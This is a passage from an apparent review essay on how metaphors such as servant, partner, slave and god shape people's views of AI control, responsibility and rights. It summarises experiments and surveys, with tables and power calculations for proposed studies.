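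"Corion can turn itself on at any time" is a factual claim. If it is true, an owner who wants Corion to stay off will have trouble keeping it off, whatever metaphor the manufacturer uses. Someone who becomes more worried after reading it is responding to information about a machine, as they would on learning that a car has faulty brakes. "Corion is a servant" may bring such claims to mind, but it doesn't state any of them.

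A metaphor could therefore affect judgments in two steps. It would first lead people to believe, for example, that the AI has feelings, and this belief would then change how they think people should treat it. The Corion experiments test only the second step. They show that beliefs about autonomy and feelings can influence moral consideration, but not that a word like "servant" or "partner" produces those beliefs.

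They also suggest that the combined effect could be tiny. In the first experiment, telling people outright that Corion was autonomous raised their ratings of its autonomy by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised perceived harm by only 0.28. The description in the art experiment made the AI seem more human-like by about 0.3. If a metaphor raised perceived autonomy by the same amount, and the effect on perceived harm shrank in proportion, the result would be:

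0.28 × 0.3 / 3.2 ≈ 0.026

A study would need more than 20,000 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The calculation assumes that a metaphor works only by making the AI seem more autonomous and that the relationship is linear, and both assumptions could be wrong. A metaphor can also suggest who should give orders, even if it doesn't change readers' beliefs about the AI's abilities.

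To separate the effect of the noun from the effect of the facts, an experimenter could tell every reader the same things about the hospital rota software: it starts when the head nurse opens it, it has no feelings, and the nurse approves every rota. Some readers would see it called a "tool", others a "servant" or a "colleague". They would all then say how independent they think the software is and who should control it. If "servant" readers differed from "tool" readers on control but not on independence, the metaphor would have changed their judgment about control without changing how independent they thought the software was.

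## AI assistants described as servants or partners

Corion is fictional, but many people have given orders to Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri for years. If a company calls such a product a "servant" or a "partner", its customers may already have their own idea of who is in charge. Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg (2023), in *Servant by default?*, asked 729 regular users of these assistants, mostly in the UK, how they saw their relationship with the assistant. Of these users, 367 answered in June 2021 and the other 362 in November 2022, before ChatGPT became popular.

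### A leader and a follower

The researchers adapted a questionnaire about relationships between people. Users rated 17 statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"), and the answers fell into three groups. Hierarchy covered statements such as "You are like leader and follower". Exchange was about getting a fair return for what one puts in. Companionship was about being peers, deciding things together or belonging together.

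The table gives the average ratings in both samples. The correlations come from the 2021 sample and adjust for the other two views.

| View of the assistant | Average, 2021 and 2022 | Correlation with human-likeness | Correlation with warmth | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 4.74, 4.86 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Exchange | 4.29, 4.35 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Companionship | 2.46, 2.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

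Users saw much more hierarchy than companionship. But those who saw a strong hierarchy found their assistant about as human-like as other users did, and trusted it about as much. With 367 people, these correlations have a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the survey is unlikely to have missed a strong relationship.

Hierarchy may predict so little because the statements used to measure it don't distinguish a servant from a tool. "One directs the work, the other pretty much follows" is true of both a butler and a dishwasher. If some users had a butler in mind and others a dishwasher, their ratings of hierarchy would have little to do with how human the assistant seemed. Tschopp and colleagues suggest instead that hierarchy may predict so little because so many users see it. This is not very convincing, because ratings of hierarchy varied more from person to person than ratings of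 exchange or companionship.

Hierarchy and companionship were also almost uncorrelated (−0.03 in 2021 and −0.07 in 2022). Someone who gives Alexa orders is therefore about as likely as anyone else to see it as a companion, and an experimenter can't assume that making an assistant seem more like a partner will make it seem less like a servant.

The 2022 survey included a small experiment on wording. Half of the users read about their "voice assistant" and the other half about their "conversational AI". The researchers preregistered a prediction that "assistant" would strengthen the sense of hierarchy and weaken the other two views. Instead, all three ratings were slightly higher with "voice assistant" (*d* ≈ 0.22), and the label did not significantly change their relative strength.

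People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that people often describe their relationship with a conversational agent in ways that don't match how they interact with it. A user could describe Alexa as a follower and still take its advice on what to buy.

### When a partner lets people down

*Falling out with AI-buddies* (Huang, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) examines how people react when an assistant presented as a partner or a servant fails. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), contains an earlier version of this research and describes four experiments in detail.

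Participants read about an invented virtual assistant called Q, described either as a servant that worked for its owner or as a partner that worked with its owner. They also read a sample conversation in a matching style and wrote a few lines about how Q could serve them or work with them.

The first experiment measured how close 129 people felt to Q. Each person chose one of seven pictures showing two circles, one for themselves and one for Q, with different amounts of overlap. Those who read the partner version chose more overlap (*d* ≈ 0.39), but did not rate Q as significantly more competent or more human-like. The description seems to have changed how people saw the relationship without changing what they thought Q was like. The Corion experiments could not show this because they changed the facts about the machine.

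In the next two experiments (239 and 201 people), Q searched for a flat on its own, and its owner either loved one of the flats or was disappointed by all of them. In the last experiment (137 people), Q booked a restaurant for a friend's birthday and the evening went very badly. All ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Q as servant | Q as partner |
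|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility after the failed flat search | 4.23 | 5.19 |
| Q's responsibility after the successful flat search | 4.90 | 6.00 |
| Intention to use Q again after the failed flat search | 5.16 | 4.46 |
| Intention to use Q again after the restaurant | 4.72 | 3.99 |
| Confidence in dealing with AI after the restaurant | 5.44 | 4.84 |

People blamed themselves more when Q was described as a partner than when it was described as a servant, although they had only asked it for help. The second flat-search experiment found a similar difference in self-blame (4.26 for servant and 5.06 for partner). In the first experiment, people did not blame Q any less when it was a partner. They could blame themselves more without blaming Q less because they rated each party separately, whereas the managers in the "AI employee" experiment had to divide 100% of the responsibility.

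Huang attributes the self-blame to the overlap between the circles. People who see a friend as part of themselves tend to share responsibility for what the friend does, and the same may be true of an AI partner. Some participants, however, may have meant only that they were responsible for trusting Q with the job. If the effect is real, it could benefit manufacturers, because customers who see a product as their partner may accept part of the blame for its faults.

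After the assistant failed, people were less willing to use it again if it had been described as a partner rather than a servant, by about 0.7 points in both scenarios. After it succeeded, they were equally willing to use either version again. The experiments measured intentions towards a product that doesn't exist, so they can't show how many people would actually stop using an assistant.

Huang had predicted the opposite, that people would give a partner a second chance. Huang then proposed that a partner's failure makes people doubt their own ability to deal with AI, and tested this on new participants in the restaurant experiment. Their confidence was lower in the partner version. But they rated their confidence after saying whether they would use Q again, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit that answer.

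A simpler explanation might be disappointment, since people may expect a partner to know what they like. Huang and colleagues found that emphasizing the AI's ability to learn reduced the partner's disadvantage. This finding fits either explanation, because an assistant that learns is less likely to repeat its mistake, and its owner has more reason to expect success next time.

The thesis experiments also had no version that described Q only as an assistant, so it is unclear whether the servant description protected Q or the partner description harmed it. Some participants could also have guessed the experiments' purpose, because they read that the company wanted to present Q as a "trusty" partner or servant.

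### An independent servant and a dependent partner

Q worked without supervision, so Huang's experiments can't show whether the best description depends on how independently an AI acts. In three experiments published in 2026 in the *Journal of Research in Interactive Marketing*, Liu, Mei and Zhu varied both the description and the product's autonomy. Their 960 participants rated highly autonomous products more favourably when they were described as servants, but preferred less autonomous products when they were described as partners.

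This result is appealing to anyone who sells AI agents. People may worry about a machine that acts on its own initiative, and calling it a servant may reassure them that someone still controls it. A machine that needs constant instructions doesn't pose that threat, so sellers can describe it as a friend.

To explain why a servant might be reassuring, it helps to look at an older experiment on gambling.

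### A slot machine with a face

Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, proposed that when people see a thing as human-like, they apply their feelings about other people to it. Someone who feels powerful among people would therefore expect to control a human-like thing and see less risk in it, while someone who feels powerless would expect it to have power over them.

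In their first experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when either they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then looked at a picture of a slot machine. Three red bars at the top either formed two eyes and a mouth or joined into a single strip. The students rated how risky the game was, how likely they were to win and how big the prize would be, and the researchers combined these answers into a risk score.

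In the second experiment, another 84 students did the same writing task and then read a health message, this time about skin cancer. One version described skin cancers as members of a "crime family", from petty thieves to killers, and the other used ordinary medical language. These students also rated how well they could resist or fight off the disease.

| Rating | Powerful: human-like | Powerful: plain | Powerless: human-like | Powerless: plain |
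|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the slot machine (1–7) | 4.53 | 5.02 | 5.41 | 4.81 |
| Risk of skin cancer (1–9) | 6.08 | 7.00 | 7.45 | 6.59 |
| Control over skin cancer (1–7) | 4.56 | 3.71 | 3.75 | 4.37 |

As Kim and McGill predicted, students who felt powerful saw less risk in the human-like version, and students who felt powerless saw more. The difference in how the two groups responded was statistically significant in both experiments. The drop in risk among the powerful students was less certain on its own, because chance would produce differences that large about 9 times in 100 for the slot machine and 8 in 100 for skin cancer.

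The samples were small, with about 15 students per group in the first experiment and 21 in the second, and some of the effects were suspiciously large. Among students who felt powerful, giving the machine a face by moving three bars in a picture raised willingness to play from 2.27 to 4.13 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is an effect size of about 1.5, more than ten times the average effect of a political metaphor. The true effect is probably much smaller.

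Kim and McGill describe the feeling of control as an illusion. A slot machine's odds are the same for every player, and remembering being a team captain doesn't protect skin from the sun.

Applied to AI, their theory suggests that describing an assistant as a servant makes people more willing to let it act alone. The word "servant" gives the AI a low-status human role and makes the reader its master, so the reader feels able to control it and sees less risk in it. If this is right, people should feel more in control of a servant than of a partner, especially when the AI is highly autonomous, and this feeling should explain why they view the servant more favourably.

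The theory also implies that the servant frame could backfire. In these experiments, the students' feeling of power came from their memories, not from the description of the machine. Someone who usually feels powerless may not feel like a master just because a company says so, and may see a human-like servant as one more person to worry about.

### Does the servant role make people feel in control?

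The preferences that Liu and colleagues found fit the hypothesis, but their explanation doesn't. They attribute the effect to "self-AI integration", the extent to which people accept a product as an extension of themselves. This resembles Huang's overlapping circles more than a master's sense of power. The explanation also conflicts somewhat with Huang's results, in which people felt closer to Q as a partner even though it acted independently.

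Tschopp and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hu, Lu and Wang, which found that people who felt more power over Alexa saw less risk in shopping with it, if they desired power. This is some evidence that feeling power over an AI is related to perceived risk, but it does not support the claim that the word "servant" produces that feeling.

The best test of that claim comes from research on job titles. In *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*, Yanit (2025) ran three experiments, each with about 300 people, that gave the same AI either a modest title or a grander one. Participants rated the AI as lower in status when it was called an assistant, although an assistant isn't quite a servant. They also rated statements such as "I could make this AI obey me" and "I could dominate this AI", which measure the feeling of control much more directly than Huang's question about confidence.

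The last column of the table shows how much the "assistant" title raised people's sense of control, in points on a 1-to-7 scale, after adjusting for how human-like the AI seemed. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Titles | Willingness to use: "assistant" | Willingness to use: higher title | Effect of "assistant" on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assistant or task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.28) |
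| Teaching assistant or teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 | 0.14 (−0.12 to 0.39) |
| Credit assistant or credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 | −0.02 (−0.32 to 0.28) |

The title had no clear effect on felt control in any of the experiments. The average of the three results, weighted by precision, is an effect size of about 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.13. A small effect is still possible, but a medium one is very unlikely. In a separate survey of 309 people about a home assistant, those who gave the AI a higher status felt slightly more in control of it, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

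The title affected whether people wanted to use the AI. They preferred an AI called a manager or teacher to one with the matching assistant title, but they preferred a "credit assistant" to a "credit analyst". Yanit argues that the preference reversed because people look for a helper when a mistake could hurt them. The "analyst" also seemed riskier than the "assistant" (*d* ≈ 0.25). A subordinate title may therefore make an AI seem safer when the stakes are high, though apparently not by making people feel more in control.

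But the three experiments differed in more than their stakes. A credit analyst judges people's finances, while a teacher helps them learn, so people may have had other reasons to dislike the analyst. The stakes also did not differ enormously. In a pretest, people rated how critical each task was from 1 to 7, averaging 4.5 for managing tasks at work, 5.0 for teaching and 5.4 for managing credit scores. An experiment that varied the stakes of a single job would provide better evidence of their effect.

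### Rupert at the hotel and the restaurant

Work on service robots makes the pattern Liu and colleagues found look less general. In *Exploring the impact of human-computer interaction on service robot adoption intention*, Yuan, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed people in China pictures of a robot called Rupert. They varied whether Rupert spoke to customers as a servant or a partner, and how much contact customers had with it.

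In the low-contact version of the hotel setting, staff checked guests in and the robot, Rupert, only showed them the route to their room. In the high-contact version, Rupert checked guests in and took them to their room. At the restaurant, Rupert either only delivered the food or also asked about the customer's tastes, recommended dishes and took the order. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether they would use such a robot.

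| Setting | Contact | Rupert as servant | Rupert as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (225 people) | Low | 4.80 | 4.40 |
| Hotel | High | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Restaurant (292 people) | Low | 6.06 | 5.73 |
| Restaurant | High | 5.80 | 6.12 |

People preferred a servant when they had little contact with Rupert and a partner when they had more, so neither role was better overall. Both differences were significant in both places. Results from the low-contact hotel alone could easily have suggested that people want robots to be servants.

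The high-contact Rupert also did more of the work and took more initiative, so the comparison is relevant to autonomy, even though contact and autonomy aren't the same. If the servant role makes independent machines acceptable, it should have helped most in that version, but people preferred the partner. Perhaps they care less about a robot's initiative when the stakes are as low as a soup recommendation.

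Yuan and colleagues explain the results by two kinds of trust. In the restaurant experiment, the servant's advantage at low contact was linked to greater trust in its competence, and the partner's advantage at high contact to greater trust in its warmth. The researchers did not measure whether people felt in control. The servant may appeal to people because it seems competent, since customers who only want a meal may not care about having power over the waiter.

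A third experiment, with 398 people in a supermarket setting, suggests that the task matters too. When contact was low, people trusted Rupert's competence more as a servant than as a partner if the task was complex (5.94 against 5.57), but not if it was simple. This is a little more encouraging for the hypothesis, because people have more reason to want control over a machine that does complex work. But the published figures on whether participants noticed the differences in contact and role are identical to the restaurant experiment's, and the same figures appear again for task complexity, probably because of a copying error. Two smaller pretests with their own figures confirmed that people noticed the supermarket differences in contact and complexity, but the paper has no separate figures for the difference in Rupert's role.

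### Feeling in control and being in control

Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that the servant frame works by making people feel in control. They do suggest that the frame can make some AI products more attractive, depending on the task, the amount of contact and whether the product has just failed.

Even a clear effect on people's feeling of control would not show that they had more control. The head nurse may feel like the master of the rota software because its maker calls it a servant. But if the software sends the rota to all staff at midnight and nobody can recall it, the nurse has no control over what was sent. An unjustified feeling of control could be dangerous, as it would be for the students who were keener to gamble because the slot machine had a face.

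These studies also measured commercial outcomes, such as whether people like a product, trust it or want to use it again. In *The Dual-Path Influence Mechanism of AI Interaction Types on Customer Experience*, Yu, Ke and colleagues (2026) went beyond imagined scenarios with a field experiment on partner-style and servant-style AI, but they measured customer experience. None of the studies measured views on who should oversee advanced AI, who should be able to switch it off or what rights it should have, and none described the AI as a "slave".

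Product ratings can't fill that gap, because someone who likes an obedient assistant may still want strict oversight of it.

A better test could describe the rota software in four ways, as a servant or a partner that either waits for the nurse's approval or publishes the rota by itself. Readers would say how much control they think the nurse has, and whether the hospital should let the software work without approval. If the hypothesis is right, calling the software a servant rather than a partner will raise both ratings, and will raise them more when the software publishes the rota by itself than when it waits for approval.

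This needs many readers, because it compares two differences instead of two averages. If *D* is the gap between the two effects, in standard deviations, the number of readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it is:

n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / D² = 31.36 / D²

If "servant" has an effect of 0.2 for the software that acts alone and none for the software that waits, *D* is 0.2 and the experiment needs 784 readers per version, or 3,136 in total. The effect could also reverse, as Liu and colleagues found for product ratings. If it is 0.2 in favour of the servant in one case and 0.2 in favour of the partner in the other, *D* is 0.4 and the experiment needs 784 readers in total.

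The experiment could also test whether the feeling of control is mistaken. In the versions where the software acts alone, all readers would learn that nobody can recall a published rota. They would later say whether the nurse could still stop one. If more "servant" readers than "partner" readers wrongly said yes, the "servant" metaphor would have made people overestimate human control over the software.

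## The slave comparison and rights for AI

The word "slave" matters most for judgments about rights, because human slaves were people whose owners denied them rights. The experiments on AI servants and partners did not use the word. Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who wrote that robots should be slaves, wanted the comparison to stop people from giving rights to machines.

### Servants without personhood

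In the mid-1990s, Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. According to *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, her first paper about this attracted little interest, as did a second attempt under a new title. For the third, she chose a title that would get her message across.

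Bryson (2010) argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves instead of companions. She used "robot" to mean any artificial thing that perceives and acts in the world, including a digital assistant that talks. She used "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not "people you own".

Bryson's argument starts from the claim that people own robots. People design and make them, and choose their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. She considers servants useful, and thinks having them is fine as long as nobody is dehumanised. Since a robot can serve without being a person, she concludes that owning one wrongs nobody. But she thinks that letting people believe their robots are persons would do harm.

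One harm is that people may waste their limited time for relationships on machines. The other is misplaced responsibility. When a tool causes damage, the operator is usually to blame, or the manufacturer if the tool was defective. If an army can blame an autonomous gun, its commanders may escape blame. Bryson saw no more reason to treat the gun as a moral agent than to treat a dishwasher as one. She also gave the example of an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

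The portrait experiment only partly supports this worry, because describing the AI as an independent artist made the technologist seem more responsible, not less.

Bryson's chapter also gave robot makers a duty to build only robots that nobody could owe anything to. Makers should, where possible, avoid building robots that suffer or look human. They should also back up each robot's memory elsewhere, so that nobody in a fire hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot. Bryson later concluded in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Her argument therefore opposes making machines with feelings and does not permit enslaving them.

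Bryson's argument doesn't depend on the word "slave". She also called robots tools, and she suggested that readers who dislike the idea of servants think of a robot as an extension of its owner's mind.

Bryson later dropped the word "slave" from her talks, though she did not change her mind about owning robots. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explained that she had expected the word to mark robots as non-human because she took it for granted that everyone agrees humans can't be slaves. She had since realised that nobody can use it "without invoking its human history".

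### Objections to the comparison

The injustice of slavery was that people were treated as property. Someone who hears a robot called a slave may therefore conclude, like Helena in Čapek's play, that it should be free.

The philosopher David Gunkel, a frequent critic of Bryson's proposal, objects that comparing robots to slaves doesn't settle whether they are persons or things, because slaves had a status somewhere between the two. This ambiguity can even support the opposite conclusion from Bryson's. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo draw on the *peculium*, the property that a Roman master let a slave manage, to argue for a form of legal personality for AI. A slave was not a legal person but could still do business with this property. By analogy, an AI system could have some legal powers without having all the rights of a human being.

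Another objection is that servitude may be wrong even if the servant likes it. The philosophers Steve Petersen and Eric Schwitzgebel have debated whether a willing servant, such as a robot designed to enjoy serving, can still be wronged. An essay in Technology and Society argues that servitude is bad even for someone who chooses it, because the master can choose at any moment to stop being kind. The essay bases this argument on Aristotle's account of a good human life, although Aristotle himself defended slavery.

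A defender of willing servants could answer that the law can restrain the master, as employment law restrains employers, though a servant with enforceable protections is no longer much of a slave. The objection also applies only to a being with interests of its own, which Bryson's robots would not have. Calling a machine a slave or a colleague doesn't help anyone find out whether it has interests.

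### Navon's virtuous owner

In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Navon (2021) defended a version of the slave comparison for robots that look and act human but have no consciousness. Navon saw a danger in both of the usual attitudes to these robots. Treating one as a mere tool may make its owner callous towards people, much as Kant thought cruelty to animals does, while an owner who treats it as a friend may neglect real friends for a machine that understands nothing.

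Navon takes his solution from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who wrote that the law let a master work a slave relentlessly but that virtue required kinder treatment. A good master shared every dish with the slave, spoke calmly and listened to complaints. For a robot's owner, this means saying "please" and "thank you" and never shouting at the robot or hitting it. Navon doesn't defend any form of human slavery.

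The obvious difficulty is that slavery corrupted slaveholders. Navon quotes Frederick Douglass's account of a kind mistress who became fierce after she learned to be a slaveholder. Navon answers that society made her cruel by teaching her to treat a slave as less than human, and that an obedient machine gives its owner no reason to use force. This answer is speculative, since Douglass's story fits equally well with the idea that having absolute power over someone changes a person.

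Navon wants to keep the word "slave" because it is repugnant. Owners who began to think of a robot as a real companion would have to see themselves as slaveholders. Navon expects them to recoil from that thought and remember that the robot is only a machine.

### Would the word lower or raise support for rights?

This claim and Bryson's original choice of word both rest on a psychological prediction, that calling a robot a "slave" would make people less inclined to treat it as a person. The critics' objection suggests the opposite, that the word reminds people of human slaves and so makes the robot seem more like someone with a claim to freedom.

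No published experiment appears to have described the same AI to different people as a "slave", a "servant" or "property" and then measured their support for its rights.

A test could change only the noun for the hospital rota software, but the average result could hide opposite reactions. If "slave" lowered support for rights by 0.3 standard deviations among half of the readers and raised it by 0.3 among the others, the average effect would be zero, however many people took part. The standard deviation of the ratings would rise by only about 4%, because √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04.

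Researchers would therefore have to predict how each reader will react, perhaps by first asking whether a machine could ever have feelings. If the answers separated the two halves perfectly, the gap between the two effects would be 0.6. The formula for comparing two differences then gives 31.36 / 0.6², or about 88 readers in each of four groups. If the answers separated them less accurately, the study would need more readers.

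A less obvious method would be to hide the label among other details. In *features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, 1,163 people evaluated 30,238 profiles of artificial entities, about 26 per person. The profiles varied at random on 11 features, all of which affected how wrong people thought it would be to harm the entity. Researchers could add a label, such as "servant" or "slave", as a twelfth feature.

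The questions would also have to separate concern for the machine from disapproval of its owner. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of reactions to robot abuse, participants discussed property and whether the robot could feel if the victim was a six-legged spider robot. With more human-like robots, they talked more about the abuser's character. The study varied the robots' appearance and not their labels, but the label "slave" could also make people think worse of an owner without making them want rights for the software.

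### Eleven rights in three wordings

The nearest existing test is an experiment by Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*. They asked 1,270 Americans on Mechanical Turk about 11 rights for future robots or AI programs. Two of these, the right to choose an occupation and the right to be paid, came from the comparison with slaves, who were denied both.

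Each statement had three possible wordings, assigned at random. The direct wording made the machine the subject, as in "Robots should receive payment for their work". The explicit wording added the word "right". The indirect wording made the machine the object or left it in the background, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs".

People answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), once before and once after reading information about legal rights. The last column of the table shows how wording affected the first answers. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d* in samples this large. Where one wording differed from the other two, the column shows the smaller of the two differences.

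| Right | Before | After | Effect of wording on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 0.17 | 0.21 | Explicit lower (0.39) |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | Explicit lower (0.18) |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | Explicit higher (0.18) |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | Explicit lower (0.18) |
| Choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | Indirect higher (0.36) |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 | Explicit higher (0.08) |
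| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | Explicit lower (0.07) |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | Indirect higher (0.20) |
| Making contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | Indirect higher (0.46) |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 | Indirect lower (0.21) |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | Indirect higher (0.16) |

On average, people opposed every right except protection from cruelty. The two rights based on the comparison with slavery, free choice of occupation and payment, ranked between the most and least popular. Support for free choice of occupation was clearly higher with the indirect wording. The difference for payment could be due to chance, since with about 420 people per wording, a gap must reach roughly 0.14 to be significant.

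Lima and colleagues compare these results to the influence of metaphors on lawmaking. But none of the three wordings likened robots to anything, and some changed the meaning of the statement. The indirect version for contracts was "Valid contracts can have robots as parties". Someone could agree with that as a prediction about the law without thinking robots *should* have the right. The published indirect examples for assets and occupation also use "can", and all three of these indirect versions raised support.

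For the right to life, by contrast, support fell when the indirect wording said that nobody should be able to turn off or kill the machine. People who might accept a vague right to life may object to losing the off-switch that most voters want. Answering this statement about rights therefore also required a judgment about control.

The result for cruelty is easier to interpret. People were more willing to say that robots should be safe from cruel treatment than that robots have a *right* to be safe from it. They may have been thinking, as Navon was, about what decent people do rather than what anyone owes a robot.

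Describing the machine as "fully autonomous" also made people slightly more favourable to rights, by 0.10 before the information and 0.17 after it.

### Rivers, companies and former slaves

Between the two rounds of questions, each person read one of four sets of cards, which took about a minute and a half on average.

| Information on the cards | People | Overall change in support (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
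| Non-human holders of legal rights, such as companies and a river in New Zealand | 306 | 0.44 |
| An explanation that legal persons need not be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars' disagreement about who qualifies | 286 | 0.14 |
| Limits on the rights of women, slaves and children, past or present | 382 | 0.13 |

The last set came closest to using slavery as an argument for robot rights, and it had the smallest effect. Lima and colleagues suggest that people did not connect the past treatment of humans with the treatment of machines. The result is some evidence against the idea that reminding people of slavery will make them want to free robots. But the cards combined slaves with two other groups and did not compare robots to any of them, so the experiment did not test the effect of calling a robot a slave.

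The non-human examples may have worked well because they gave people relevant facts. The cards explained that companies can sue and make contracts, and opinion moved furthest on those two rights, by about 0.6 points each.

Everyone read cards that leaned towards granting rights, and no group answered twice without reading any, so some people may have changed their answers to please the researchers. Lima and colleagues consider this unlikely because the changes were consistently positive, but people trying to please them would also have become more positive. Comparing two sets of cards is safer because everyone answered twice. Support rose by 0.41 points after the non-human examples and by 0.13 after the human ones.

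Even so, no right went from average opposition to average support. Of the people who had opposed rights overall, about 17% favoured them afterwards.

The researchers repeated the study with 164 people who matched the US population in gender, age and region. These participants ranked the rights in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the information and 0.66 after it. That supports the finding that people dislike some of these rights more than others. It provides little evidence about the cards, because only about 41 people read each set.

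### Robots for company and robots for profit

A description of a robot's job can also affect how people think the robot should be treated, even if the description doesn't mention rights. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, gave 151 people in London short descriptions of four robots. The robots did work such as selling things in shops in one version, and work such as keeping lonely people company in another. A third version didn't mention a job.

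People rated the capacity for emotion of the social robots, which were companions, at only 26 out of 100, compared with 14 for the economic robots, which were sales assistants, and 12 for the robots without a job. All three scored between 64 and 69 for thinking.

In the last experiment, 110 people imagined that an electromagnetic shock was about to hit a laboratory and that they could shield only three of four robots. They rated how willing they were to sacrifice each one, with 7 as the highest rating.

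| Robot's value | Social | Economic |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.95 | 3.60 |
| Low | 5.56 | 5.45 |

People were most protective of the robot with high social value, which scored 0.65 points above the robot with high economic value, an effect size of about 0.34. The difference between valuable and less valuable robots was more than three times as large, at 2.24 points. Someone could protect a valuable robot just to avoid waste, as they would protect a piano.

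Wang and Krumhuber conclude that people grant a robot moral rights because of its social value. Their evidence is that people who thought a robot would feel more pain and sadness were less willing to sacrifice it (*r* = −0.33). But people rated the robot's feelings after deciding how willing they were to sacrifice it, and may have adjusted their ratings to fit that decision. Choosing which of four robots to save also differs from supporting a law that protects robots.

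These results don't fit neatly into a simple contrast between servants and partners. A robot that looks after lonely people works as a servant, but its work resembles friendship. If calling a robot a servant changes people's views of its rights, the effect may depend on whether they imagine a nurse or a shop assistant.

### How many Americans support rights for AI

Most surveys are about AI that can feel, which makes rights easier to support than in the robot experiments. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies moral concern for animals and AI, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. In the first wave, 75% of Americans agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 48% agreed that it belongs in the "moral circle" of beings whose interests count. In 2023, 71% supported respect for sentient AI, but only 38% supported legal rights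 (Manoli et al., 2024).

Many people think a machine with feelings deserves decent treatment but don't want the law to guarantee it. Lima and colleagues found a similar gap in views on cruelty.

Martínez and Winter (2021) found similar support in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,061 people. About a third would give sentient AI legal personhood or standing to bring a case in court, a smaller share than for any other group the survey asked about.

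Americans are more supportive of not building such machines at all. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported that in late 2024, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. That agrees with Bryson's rule for robot makers, though people may support a ban because they fear the machines rather than because they want to avoid owing them anything. About 17% believed sentient AI already existed.

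The same survey compared a nationally representative sample with one from the recruitment website Prolific. The Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI, and only 57% supported the ban. An experiment on the word "slave" that used Prolific might therefore underestimate support for rights, even if random assignment made the comparison between words fair. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*) but doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

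Support for a ban also varies between surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 and found that only 31% agreed with a government ban on AI that has subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. Its scale had a neutral midpoint, and the AIMS percentages exclude people with no opinion, which may explain part of the difference.

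Dreksler and colleagues also asked how an AI system should be treated if people were confident that it had subjective experience. Respondents tended to agree that it should have some protections, such as respect and care like that given to pets. They were least supportive of giving it autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, or "computing rights" such as access to energy, which 49% favoured. A strong majority still wanted it to be accountable for its actions. Bryson, who saw robots as tools, wanted them to have neither rights nor responsibilities. Respondents would give an AI with subjective experience responsibilities but little freedom, which is closer to the position of a servant.

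## AI compared to a god

Calling an AI a god places it above its owner. This raises the questions of whether anyone could control it and whether anyone should try, whereas the slave metaphor raises the question of what the owner owes the AI.

People who compare AI to a god may mean that it is all-powerful, all-knowing, present everywhere, perfectly good, or some combination of these. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, a study of religious language about AI, Singler (2020) cites the scholar Randall Reed, who wrote that people imagine superintelligent AI as having the first three qualities. Reed treated perfect goodness as an open question, although it largely decides whether people would defer to such a machine or oppose building it.

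Both people who are enthusiastic about advanced AI and people who worry about it compare it to a god. Giulio Prisco is a founder of the Turing Church, a movement of transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology. In 2018 Prisco wrote that people would "build Gods" and "become Gods", and would one day resurrect the dead. Wulfsohn (2018) used the comparison to describe the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity, in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

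Some people imagine an AI with the power of a god but reject the label. In 2002 Mitchell Howe answered questions about the "Sysop", an imagined AI named after the systems operator who runs a computer network. He said it would not be a god, because it would expect no worship, could take no credit for creating the universe and would "take orders from mortals", as a servant does.

### Oracle, genie and sovereign

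The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AI systems by what people would ask them to do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals in the world.

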